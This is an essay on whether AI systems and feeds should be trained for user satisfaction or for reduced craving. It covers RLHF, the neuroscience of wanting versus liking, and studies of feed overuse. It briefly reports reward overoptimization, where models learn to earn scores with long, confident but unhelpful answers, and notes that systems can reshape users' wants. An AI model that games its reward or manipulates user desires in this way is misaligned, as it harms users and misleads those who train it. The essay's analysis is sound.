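# Whether AI systems should be trained to maximize user satisfaction or to reduce frustrated craving

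## What could it mean to train an AI system for its user's good?

Companies train and tune chatbots, video feeds and other AI products on records of how people respond to them, including ratings, clicks, return visits and choices between two candidate answers. Designers use these records as a proxy for whether the product did its user any good, which they cannot observe directly. How well the proxy works depends on what a person's good consists of, and the serious answers to that question conflict.

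Suppose a tenant opens a chatbot at ten in the evening to write a letter asking a former landlord to return a deposit. The letter takes ten minutes and comes out well. The chatbot then offers to explain the local rules on deposits, the tenant asks a follow-up question, the conversation drifts to an old quarrel with a flatmate, and at eleven the tenant is still typing. The company's log shows a long session, about forty more messages and a thumbs up. Were the last fifty minutes good for the tenant?

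One might answer by asking whether the tenant enjoyed them, whether this was what the tenant wanted from the evening, or whether the tenant was at ease rather than typing on out of a restless need for the next reply. Each question corresponds to a different welfare target, the account of a user's good that designers intend a training objective to serve.

### Three targets

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is merely useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. Objective lists contain goods such as knowledge or friendship, and critics call them élitist because the goods count even for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Hedonism and desire theories each offer a target that a designer could adopt without drawing up a list of goods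 on the user's behalf.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the classical utilitarian, measured both by intensity and duration, which makes the hedonic target a sum over moments:

*Hedonic score = sum over moments of (pleasure − displeasure)*

Pleasure here includes much more than bodily pleasure. People enjoy hamburgers, Shakespeare and water polo, and these experiences don't seem to share any one sensation, so some philosophers define a pleasure as any experience that the person wants to continue. That definition makes hedonism similar to a desire theory. It would also imply that a long session with an AI system is good evidence of pleasure, which is risky to assume if, as some psychologists argue, people can want something without liking it.

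Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, adds that on most versions a stronger desire counts for more, both when the person gets its object and when they do not. The preference target is then:

*Preference score = sum of the strengths of fulfilled preferences − sum of the strengths of frustrated ones*

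Many theorists who accept this outline count only what a person wants for its own sake. On this view, someone who wants snow only for a skiing trip gains nothing from it if the trip is cancelled. Some theorists would ask which whole life the person would prefer to lead, instead of summing over separate desires.

The remaining candidate falls outside the usual sorting. Gloor (2017), in *Tranquilism*, argues that an experience is as good as it can be if and only if it contains no craving for change, where a craving is a consciously felt need for one's present experience to be different. Stronger cravings are worse. Gloor does not give a formula, but an optimizer needs one, and the simplest is:

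*Craving score = −(sum over moments of the strength of craving)*

Pleasure doesn't count directly toward this target, although it can help by crowding out whatever was bothering the person. The best possible score is zero, while the other two sums have no built-in maximum.

The three can differ about the tenant, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that staying brings fifty minutes of mild pleasure, at one unit a minute, and ten units of displeasure from tiredness and impatience. The tenant wants another reply forty times, each time with strength 1, and always gets it. Before each reply, the tenant feels impatient for half a minute, at one unit a minute, which makes twenty units of craving in total. Staying also frustrates the tenant's wish, of strength 30, to be asleep by half past ten. If the tenant stops after the letter, they are asleep by then and feel nothing in particular.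 The letter counts equally either way, so it can be left out.

| | Chats until eleven | Stops after the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic score | 50 − 10 = 40 | 0 |
| Preference score | 40 − 30 = 10 | 30 |
| Craving score | −20 | 0 |

Continuing to chat does better than stopping on the hedonic score and worse on the other two. If the wish for sleep has strength 10 instead of 30, chatting also does better on the preference score, by 30 to 10. Stopping still does better on the craving score, because the forty fulfilled wishes add nothing and the impatience before each one counts against the session.

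### What "satisfaction" runs together

People who build chatbots tend to use a vaguer word for the goal, "satisfaction". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts the scores used in training with the true goal of "actual user satisfaction". That phrase could mean at least four things.

Training an AI system for its user's good could mean training it to earn good ratings. A user gives a rating at one moment, usually for one reply, and may click the thumbs up out of courtesy or because the answer sounded confident. Training for the user's good could also mean training the system to give users pleasant feelings, which they may have without clicking anything.

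A fulfilled desire is different again, because it is a fact about the world. The tenant wants the deposit back, and that desire is fulfilled if the landlord pays three weeks after the session ends. On standard desire theories, the tenant doesn't have to feel anything when this happens. Heathwood illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. Parfit found it implausible that the recovery would make his own life go better, and some desire theorists now count a fulfilled desire as a benefit only if the person knows about it. Even then, a person can know they got what they wanted without enjoying it.

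The last sense is contentment, an experience that the person feels no need to change. Gloor's examples are meditative calm and flow, the state of being so absorbed in a task that it seems to run by itself and time passes quickly. Few people would call either intensely pleasurable. At ten to eleven the tenant might be in such a state, or might be fidgeting and checking for each reply, and the company's log would look much the same either way.

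A desire is frustrated when the person does not get what they want, whether or not they feel the lack. If a landlord has already spent a tenant's deposit, the tenant's desire to get it back is frustrated even while the tenant sleeps. A craving has to be felt, so it stops when the tenant falls asleep. Gloor describes an office worker who longs to be at the beach and a minute later is enjoying a conversation with a colleague. The desire to be at the beach, if it persists, is as frustrated as before, but the craving has gone. For Gloor, that removes the problem, because getting what one craves and forgetting about it are equally good ways for a craving to end, and neither makes the earlier moment of craving any better.

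Many desires involve no craving. Gloor distinguishes needs that people feel in the gut from desires based on reflection, such as wanting a university degree. The tenant's wish to be asleep by half past ten may be reflective, a sensible thought about tomorrow's work that involves no craving. Frustrating that wish would then lower the score on the preference target by thirty points without lowering the score on the craving target that evening. The tenant can also crave each next reply and receive every one, so craving is high even though hardly any of those small desires are frustrated.

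### How a model learns from human choices

Engineers call the standard way of turning human judgements into model behaviour reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it at OpenAI to a broad range of written requests, in a sequence that runs roughly like this:

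1. People write examples of good answers, and a language model that already predicts text learns to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and human raters mark which they prefer.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
4. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

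In the last step, a reward model judges the answers instead of a human. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this is done because human judgement is expensive, and a model that imitates it can score as many answers as training requires. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings for some 33,000 prompts, then used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

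The link between scores and choices is a short formula. In the notation of *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), slightly simplified, the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

*P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))*

and r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of three points gives about 95%. Training nudges the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the choices that raters made.

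The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding a hundred points to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero, whereas all three welfare targets do. A reward model could predict every human choice correctly without containing any information about whether an answer left the user better off than no answer would have. Suppose a rater compares two friendly replies to the user at ten to eleven, both of which invite another message. The rater will pick the better invitation. Saying good night might have been better than either, but the data can show that only if one of the candidate replies says good night. Lambert makes the general point that the chosen answer is often just the better of the alternatives shown.

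Preference-based training also does not automatically pursue the preference target, despite the shared word. A rater judges which of two texts is better, whereas the preference target concerns what the user wants, including things that never appear in the text, such as a deposit or a night's sleep. The rater may also be someone other than the user. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, rather than to broader human values.

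Developers now also train on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics, and many teams let other AI models do some of the judging. Some chatbots ask their users to choose between two answers or give a thumbs up or down. This brings the judge closer to the person whose good is at stake, but the result is still a rating.

### Why every target needs a proxy

A proxy is a measurable signal that someone uses in place of the thing they care about. The reward model's score is a proxy for the rater's choice, which is a proxy for the user's good. Feeds rely on similar chains, with predicted clicks or viewing time in place of predicted ratings. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) point out that a person may reply to a post out of anger, click to find out what it is about, or watch a video out of temptation. None of these actions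 shows that the person values the item.

To remedy this, Milli and colleagues treat value as a hidden quantity and estimate the probability that a user values an item, given everything the user did with it. The estimate needs an anchor, a kind of behaviour whose meaning the designer is willing to stipulate. For Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that people do not value the posts on which they click it. The assumption is reasonable, but it fits the preference target better than the hedonic one. Someone may enjoy celebrity gossip and still click the button because they would rather not spend their evenings on it, and the post would then count as worthless to them. So the designer has to define value before the data can help, and Milli and colleagues see making designers face that question as part of the method.

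Every target has to be measured through a proxy. Pleasure is private and hard to compare between people, which is one reason economists turned to preferences, since choices seem to reveal them. But a choice doesn't show whether someone got what they wanted. The tenant's deposit, for example, arrives weeks after the chat, if at all. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that delayed outcomes such as reduced regret or progress towards a goal are hard to turn into frequent training signals, so training relies on immediate ones. Craving is as private as pleasure. Some of its likely signs, such as quick replies and frequent returns, are also what a company would hope to see from a happy customer, so the same return visit might count for a product under one target and against it under another.

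### Why a stronger optimizer raises the stakes

A rough proxy can be good enough under weak optimization, but it causes problems when a system searches hard for whatever scores best. Lambert cites the popular form of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and describes a typical course for RLHF in which real quality rises at first and then falls while the training score keeps climbing. The model has done more than memorize its examples. It has become better at earning the score, for instance by writing long, confident answers that are no more helpful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* likewise states that because a reward model is an imperfect proxy, optimizing its score too far can damage the real objective.

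Better measurement would narrow that gap, but it would not determine which target to measure. The choice hardly matters for a weak system. A tool that corrects the spelling and tone of the tenant's letter probably helps on all three targets, and so does choosing the best of a handful of drafts. A wider search is more likely to find drafts that do well on one target but not on another. Similarly, the best runner in a small class may also be its best swimmer, but the best runner in the world is almost certainly not the best swimmer.

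A capable system can also change what its user wants. A fluent companion with an hour to talk may greatly influence what the tenant wants by eleven o'clock, whereas a spelling checker had no such influence. The preference target counts it as a gain when a system gives someone a strong new want and then reliably meets it. The hedonic target counts only the resulting pleasure. The craving target gives no credit for a new want and may count it as a substantial loss.

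## Can people want something more while liking it less?

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, of the University of Michigan, have argued since the late 1980s that wanting a reward and enjoying it depend on partly separate brain systems, so wanting can grow while enjoyment stays the same. Most psychologists used to assume that people pursue things roughly as much as they like them. Berridge and Robinson dropped that assumption because some rats that refused all food still seemed to enjoy sugar. A designer who takes a long session as a sign of enjoyment is making the same assumption.

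"Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull towards a reward. A cue with incentive salience, such as the smell of coffee to a coffee drinker, grabs attention and draws the person or animal towards the reward. "Liking" is the pleasure the reward gives. Both are technical terms for brain processes that can occur without the conscious desire or pleasure that usually accompanies them.

### Measuring liking without measuring wanting

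Researchers had long judged how rewarding a food was by how much of it a rat ate, how often the rat chose it or how hard the rat worked for it. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) point out that all of these measure wanting, so an experimenter who infers liking from them cannot detect when wanting and liking differ.

Researchers measure liking by filming facial reactions to tastes. Babies react differently to sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, and apes, monkeys and rats make related expressions. In the rat test, an experimenter infuses a millilitre of solution into the rat's mouth over one minute through an implanted tube. A camera records the rat from below, and the experimenter counts its movements in slow motion. Tongue protrusions and paw licks count as liking, while gapes and chin rubs count as disliking. The test works even on an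 animal that wants nothing, because the rat does not have to seek or choose the solution.

These movements change with the animal's condition, which suggests they are more than reflexes to sweetness. Rats normally dislike water three times as salty as the sea, but *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) reports that rats depleted of sodium reacted to it as favourably as to sugar. An opioid injected into one cubic millimetre of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain, doubles or triples liking reactions to sugar. Injected almost anywhere else in that region, it makes the rat eat more without making it like the taste more.

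Researchers test wanting separately, using cues. In one test, a lever slides out of the wall shortly before food drops into a tray. Some rats go to the lever and gnaw it, although the food always arrives elsewhere. In another, a rat that has learned to work for sugar hears a sound that used to accompany sugar. No sugar is available, and the experimenter measures how much harder the rat works while the sound plays. A third test measures whether a rat will learn a new action just to get the cue.

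### Pulling the two apart

Dopamine is a chemical messenger between neurons. In the 1980s, the leading view was that its release in the nucleus accumbens and the nearby neostriatum produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. If so, a rat without dopamine should not enjoy sugar.

Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. To get animals with no wanting left, they excluded any rat that ate voluntarily and fed the others through a stomach tube. Twelve rats refused food throughout the 17 days after surgery. They had lost an average of 90% of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74% in the accumbens. Eight had lost more than 98% in the neostriatum, but only three had lost more than 99% in both regions.

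The twelve rats showed as many liking reactions to sugar as healthy rats did, and more to a strong solution than to a weak one. The brainstem can produce the basic movements by itself, so two further experiments tested whether these reactions still reflected an evaluation by the forebrain. In one, the experimenters gave dopamine-depleted rats a new sweet taste three times and injected them each time with something that made them ill. The rats then gaped at the taste, as healthy rats do after the same training. In the other, the drug diazepam increased liking reactions to sugar in rats with and without dopamine. The evidence is weakest for the most severe depletion because it comes from only three rats. Diazepam roughly tripled their liking reactions, but with so few rats the change was not statistically significant.

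Raising dopamine can make mice and rats pursue sweet rewards more without liking them more. Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, studied mice with only 10% of the normal amount of a protein that clears dopamine away, which left them with 70% more dopamine between their neurons. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, the mutants set off sooner than normal mice, paused less and resisted distractions better, but their facial reactions to sugar showed no extra liking. Berridge and colleagues describe a similar result with amphetamine, a drug that raises dopamine. Rats that received it in the accumbens worked harder for sugar, but only during the 30 seconds when a sugar cue was present, and they liked the sugar no more than before.

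In all of these experiments the reward was something the animals liked. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, used an object that hurt. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of an electrified rod, they used laser light to excite neurons in its central amygdala, a brain region that helps assign importance to rewards and threats. Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the light, touched the rod once or twice and then kept away. The stimulated rats touched it five times on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third, and most of them chewed it. They climbed over a barrier to reach it and worked to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks. Other rats were given a choice between sugar and cocaine, with the laser paired with one of the two rewards. They chose the paired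 reward 87% of the time, whether it was sugar or cocaine.

In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) repeated the shock experiment and found a larger effect, about 14 shocks a session against fewer than two for controls. When the experimenters switched the laser off, contacts with the rod fell to less than a quarter of their earlier level. The rats still flinched, which suggests that the laser had not numbed the pain. They also do not seem to have been seeking the laser itself. Some never worked for it when it was available without the rod, yet they sought the rod about as eagerly as the others. Any rat could also have had the laser without the shock by sitting close to the rod, and none did.

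Nguyen and Berridge concede that the rats may have wanted the rod rather than the shock. This finding is narrower than their title suggests, but it still shows that pursuit can occur without pleasure, since the rats showed no sign of liking anything the rod gave them.

### From sensitized rats to addicted people

Robinson and Berridge applied the distinction to addiction in 1993. On the usual account, people first take a drug for pleasure and later to escape the distress of withdrawal. But many people relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended, and cocaine is addictive although its withdrawal is fairly mild. Their alternative, incentive-sensitization theory, has three premises:

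1. Repeated, intermittent use of an addictive drug makes the dopamine system of a vulnerable person react more strongly to the drug and to its cues. This change is sensitization.
2. Sensitization lasts for months or years after the person stops.
3. Dopamine produces wanting and does not produce liking.

If all three are true, craving for the drug grows with use and increases sharply whenever the person encounters a cue, regardless of how the pleasure changes.

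The theory does not require people to like the drug less, although readers have often thought it does. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, accept some of the blame, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking declining. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high. Some people with addictions do report less pleasure, but there is better evidence that people want the drug more while liking it about as much as before.

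The closest thing to an experiment on people comes from Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine. Patients give normal pleasure ratings to milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about seeking rewards. Without medication, they are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. Many take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of these patients may then feel strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex.

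Other patients take far more than their prescribed dose of L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and some visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. They do not necessarily like the medicine more than other patients do. Among them, the amount of dopamine that L-dopa releases correlates with how compulsively they want the drug, but not with how much they like it. This is better evidence than a comparison of gamblers with non-gamblers, because the change in dopamine came from a prescription rather than a taste for gambling. But it doesn't explain why most patients on the same drugs are unaffected.

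Critics accept much of this but dispute how much of addiction it explains. Some hold that people with addictions mainly seek relief from distress. Robinson and Berridge agree that many do, but reply that relapse often occurs without distress. Others attribute addiction to habit, but habit does not easily explain the ingenuity people show in finding money and a dealer. Critics also question whether the theory covers opioids such as heroin, which by some accounts do not depend on dopamine in the way that cocaine does. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that it can, while recognizing that this is controversial. Their earlier retrospective cites evidence that opioids release dopamine indirectly and that heroin cues produce unusually strong responses in the dopamine-related circuits of heroin users.

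### Wanting is not the same as deciding that something is worth having

In ordinary speech, wanting something often means having a goal in mind and some idea of why reaching it would be good. The tenant's wish to be asleep by half past ten is an example. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, calls this cognitive desire and distinguishes it from incentive salience, which needs no goal or expectation. The two usually work together, since incentive salience adds urgency to what a person has decided to do. But they can conflict, as crack cocaine users sometimes show when they scrabble on the floor for white granules they know are not cocaine.

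Wanting also differs from craving, which a person has to feel. In a study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They reported no effect from either and insisted they were sampling both equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. On Gloor's view, there may be nothing wrong with such a moment, because wanting drove the users' behaviour without their feeling any need for things to be different.

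Craving and drug use are nevertheless closely linked. In a meta-analysis that Robinson and Berridge cite, each one-unit rise in measures of craving and reactions to cues was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse. Craving also depends on whether the drug seems available. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight until landing approaches.

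This matters for the preference target, which weights each preference by its strength. Suppose at ten to eleven the tenant feels a strong pull towards the next reply but also has a calm, considered wish to be in bed. If a designer estimates strength from behaviour, the pull counts for more because the tenant is still typing. A designer who wants the considered wish to prevail has to learn about it another way, such as by asking.

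### Does dopamine do something else?

Many neuroscientists think dopamine's main role is in learning. When experimenters gave monkeys a tasty liquid after a light, the monkeys' dopamine neurons at first fired when the liquid arrived. After training, the neurons fired at the light and often not at the liquid. We would expect this if dopamine were a teaching signal that helps the brain predict rewards, but also if it produced wanting, since the light had become attractive. Recordings like these therefore can't show which explanation is right.

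To separate wanting from prediction, an experimenter has to change wanting while keeping prediction constant. Berridge and colleagues describe rats that had learned to associate a cue with an unpleasantly salty taste and did not want it. When the rats ran short of sodium for the first time in their lives, the cue attracted them at once, although what it predicted had not changed and they had never tasted the salt as pleasant. The review *Dopamine in the Brain* describes mice that could not make dopamine but, after a dose of caffeine, learned where to find food in a maze. They showed what they had learned on a later day, after L-dopa had restored their dopamine.

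So animals can learn about some rewards without dopamine, and wanting can change without new learning. But dopamine probably contributes to learning as well as wanting, since the high-dopamine mice in the runway also learned the task in fewer trials.

Beeler and colleagues, in *Putting desire on a budget* (2012), defend another rival view, that dopamine governs how much energy an animal will spend. They cite experiments in which changing dopamine altered how hard animals would work for the food they preferred, but not which food they preferred when it was free. On this view, someone who keeps going back to a reward might mind the effort less rather than feel a stronger pull, and their pursuit would still be a poor guide to how much pleasure they get from it.

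Research on music is harder to reconcile with Berridge and Robinson's view because it links dopamine to pleasure itself. *Biological principles for music and mental health* (2023) reviews brain-imaging studies in which dopamine surged in the accumbens while listeners felt chills, and the accumbens responded more strongly to music that people liked more. These findings are correlational, but *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* reports that Ferreri and colleagues changed dopamine directly. L-dopa strengthened people's responses to music, and risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors, weakened them.

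One reply is that much of the pleasure of music lies in waiting for what comes next, so a drug that raises wanting would make the whole experience more intense. Another is that opioids produce the pleasure, as they seem to with sugar. *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* (2025) links musical chills to opioid release in the accumbens, though this is again a correlation. Neither reply explains away the drug result. The evidence that dopamine is not needed for liking is strong for sweet tastes, on which most of the experiments were done. Whether it is needed for pleasures that unfold over time and involve anticipation is still an open question, and a conversation is arguably more like music than like sugar in this respect.

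### Can a questionnaire separate them?

Researchers can't use a taste test to find out whether people like a video feed, so they usually ask them. A person who is asked "how much do you want this?" may report a felt craving, a considered wish or a guess about how pleasant the thing will be. If people mostly guess how pleasant it will be, ratings of wanting and liking will move together even when the underlying processes do not. Berridge and Robinson found the same problem in the old animal tests, which used one kind of measurement for both wanting and liking.

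Berridge doubts that people have good access to their own wanting and liking. In one experiment, thirsty volunteers saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Compared with neutral faces, happy faces led them to pour and drink more of a fruit drink and to be willing to pay more for it, while angry faces had the opposite effect. Their ratings of their own mood did not change. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux disagrees with Berridge. He holds that an emotion is a conscious feeling, and that what people say is the only reliable way to assess one.

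A person's own report may be the best evidence about welfare, even if it misses what drives their behaviour, because the hedonic and craving targets both concern what people feel. Nor can anyone consistently dismiss questionnaires altogether while relying on the ten-year study of drinkers, who reported their own wanting and liking. When the two ratings move apart over years, as theirs did, people are evidently not just giving the same answer twice. It is harder to tell whether they are when the ratings move together.

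Some researchers instead have people choose quickly between foods and count faster choices as stronger "implicit wanting". *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* reports that a meal reduced lean people's hunger without reducing their implicit wanting in the same way, so the test measures something other than hunger. But people might also choose a food quickly because they expect to enjoy it. The review adds that studies comparing obese and lean people at one point in time cannot show whether strong wanting causes overeating or results from it.

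### Most wanting is ordinary

The rats without dopamine liked sugar as much as ever but would have starved without a feeding tube. Wanting keeps animals alive, and in ordinary life people usually like what they want. Hunger, for example, makes people both want food more and enjoy it more. Even drugs often don't cause excessive wanting. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that under 4% of people prescribed opioids for pain develop problems. A strong desire is therefore not evidence of harm unless there is some sign that the person wants the thing more than they enjoy it, or more than they would wish to on reflection.

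These experiments also don't show that digital products act on people as drugs do. Amphetamine raises dopamine by acting chemically on the brain, whereas an app can affect the brain only through what its user sees, hears and does. Robinson and Berridge devised their theory only for drugs, but they now think some vulnerable people may become sensitized without any drug, because compulsive gamblers and binge eaters show heightened brain responses to gambling and food cues. Most of that evidence compares people who already have the problem with people who don't, so the heightened responses could have existed before the problem began.

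Rats are more attracted to a cue that is followed by a reward half the time than to one that is followed by a reward every time, even though the reliable cue is the better predictor. A feed in which only some posts are worth reading resembles the unreliable cue. This resemblance is a good reason to measure wanting and liking separately in people who use feeds and chatbots, but it doesn't show what those measurements would find.

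## Does longer use of a feed show that it serves its users?

People stay longer on a feed when it gets better, but also when it gets harder to leave, and session lengths alone don't show which has happened. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl to be kind, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

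Critics of feeds often blame advertising, which gives platforms a reason to keep people watching. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even a platform whose only aim is to benefit its users can make them worse off if it takes what they do as evidence of what they want.

### Two selves in one session

In their model, a user sees one item after another, and two selves share control. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides. The reflective self also decides whether to open the feed at all, and it takes into account how long the impulsive self is likely to keep going. The model has four quantities:

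- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

While the reflective self is interested, the user gains *v* − *W* from each item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Once the reflective self has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it and each one costs *W*. But the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Adding the two parts gives:

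*Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

*Net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)*

Suppose an item is worth 2, the alternative is worth 1, and the chance of still wanting more after each item is 0.8. The reflective self then wants five items on average, for a total net value of 5. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish.

| Chance that impulse takes over (*p*) | Items per session | Net value |
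|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 14 if the user came | −4 if the user came |

In the last row, the user foresees the loss and stays away, so the session length is zero. Sessions are longest when *p* is 5/6, where they last ten items and have a net value of zero. A platform that raised *p* in small steps and checked session length after each one would see sessions keep getting longer until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

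The platform could also have reached nine items by holding the user's interest for longer. If *p* stays at 0.2 and *q* rises to about 0.89, an average session has nine items and a net value of 8.5. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish this user from the one whose nine items have a net value of 1.

Moreish content can benefit users, because it may also be worth more to them. Suppose the value of an item is 2 + *p*. Net value peaks at about 6.5, when *p* is 0.55 and sessions last about six items. Session length peaks at more than fourteen items, when net value has again fallen to zero. A platform that removed everything tempting would leave its users worse off than one whose sessions lasted about six items.

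Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's preferences as the user's own, so their net value is closest to a preference target that ignores impulses. They assume the extra items are worthless, whereas a hedonist would want to know whether the user enjoyed them. Their model also has no term for craving, so a user who watches those items in absorbed calm gets the same score as one who is restless throughout.

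### What a recommendation displaces

The value of an hour on a feed also depends on what the user would have done instead. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each option two properties: enrichment, the value a person gets from it, and temptation, its immediate appeal. People choose the option with the highest score:

*Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation*

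The weight λ varies between people. One of the three authors once rented the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. The author eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

The following table uses options like those that Anwar and colleagues discuss, with invented numbers and λ set at 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
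|---|---|---|---|
| Talk on language models | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat video | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Online gambling (off the platform) | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Exam revision (off the platform) | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |

The science show is the best recommendation for someone who would otherwise gamble. That person would gamble rather than watch the talk, and even the cat video would be better for them than gambling. The show is a bad recommendation for a student who would otherwise revise, because the student would watch it and lose four points of enrichment. The platform should recommend either nothing or the talk, which the student would skip in order to revise. More viewing therefore helps the gambler and harms the student, although both would watch the show if it were recommended.

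Anwar and colleagues propose recommending whichever item gives the highest expected enrichment, taking the alternatives into account. In simulations with 1,000 users, this did better than ranking by clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. It also did better in a test based on real film ratings, but they had to simulate which films people were offered and assume that temptation did not affect the ratings. The test therefore shows that the method works if people's choices fit the model, which has not yet been shown. They add that the model suits YouTube or Netflix better than social feeds, where people take in a post almost as soon as they see it.

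*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) applies a similar idea to outings. Its recommender suggests an outing only if the benefit to the user is likely enough to outweigh the burden of getting there. This too has been tried only in simulation.

Both approaches treat the available content as fixed, but creators adapt to whatever a platform rewards. In Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier's *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), creators can raise engagement by improving their work or by adding tricks such as clickbait, which take less effort and which users dislike. Users leave if the content becomes worse than their alternative, so creators who compete for engagement have reason to add tricks along with just enough quality to keep users from leaving. Immorlica and colleagues prove that users can end up worse off than if the platform picked at random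 from everything worth their time, since random selection doesn't reward tricks. The proof doesn't establish that this has happened on any actual platform.

### Paying people to scroll less

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated how much real use is unwanted. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other.

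One was a payment of $2.50 for each hour people cut from their use over three weeks. It reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The paid group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. So using the apps today seems to increase use later, an effect that the two-selves model leaves out.

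The other treatment let people set daily time limits that they usually could not override on the spot. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests that they had been using the apps more than they wished.

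From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than the 22 minutes they measured because using the apps less now also weakens the habit later. The larger figure depends on assumptions about how habits fade. Their follow-up brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

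Using the apps less improved people's wellbeing only slightly. The payments raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment had a detectable effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The brief compares this with experiments in which people deactivated their accounts. Four weeks without Facebook improved a similar index by 0.09 standard deviations. In a 2025 experiment, five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a related index by about 0.05.

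The hour that people gave up was therefore probably about as good, on the hedonic target, as whatever replaced it. It looks worse on a preference target that favours considered wishes, since people were willing to pay to get some of that time back. The evidence on craving is less direct. Both treatments reduced reports of using the phone mindlessly, struggling to put it down and using it as a distraction from anxiety. Craving might cause any of these, but none of the questions was about whether people felt a need for their experience to be different.

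People can overuse apps and still be better off with them, because they may value the first hundred minutes of a day's use even if they waste the last 48. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users a total of roughly $20 billion a year, while estimates of a single platform's value to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

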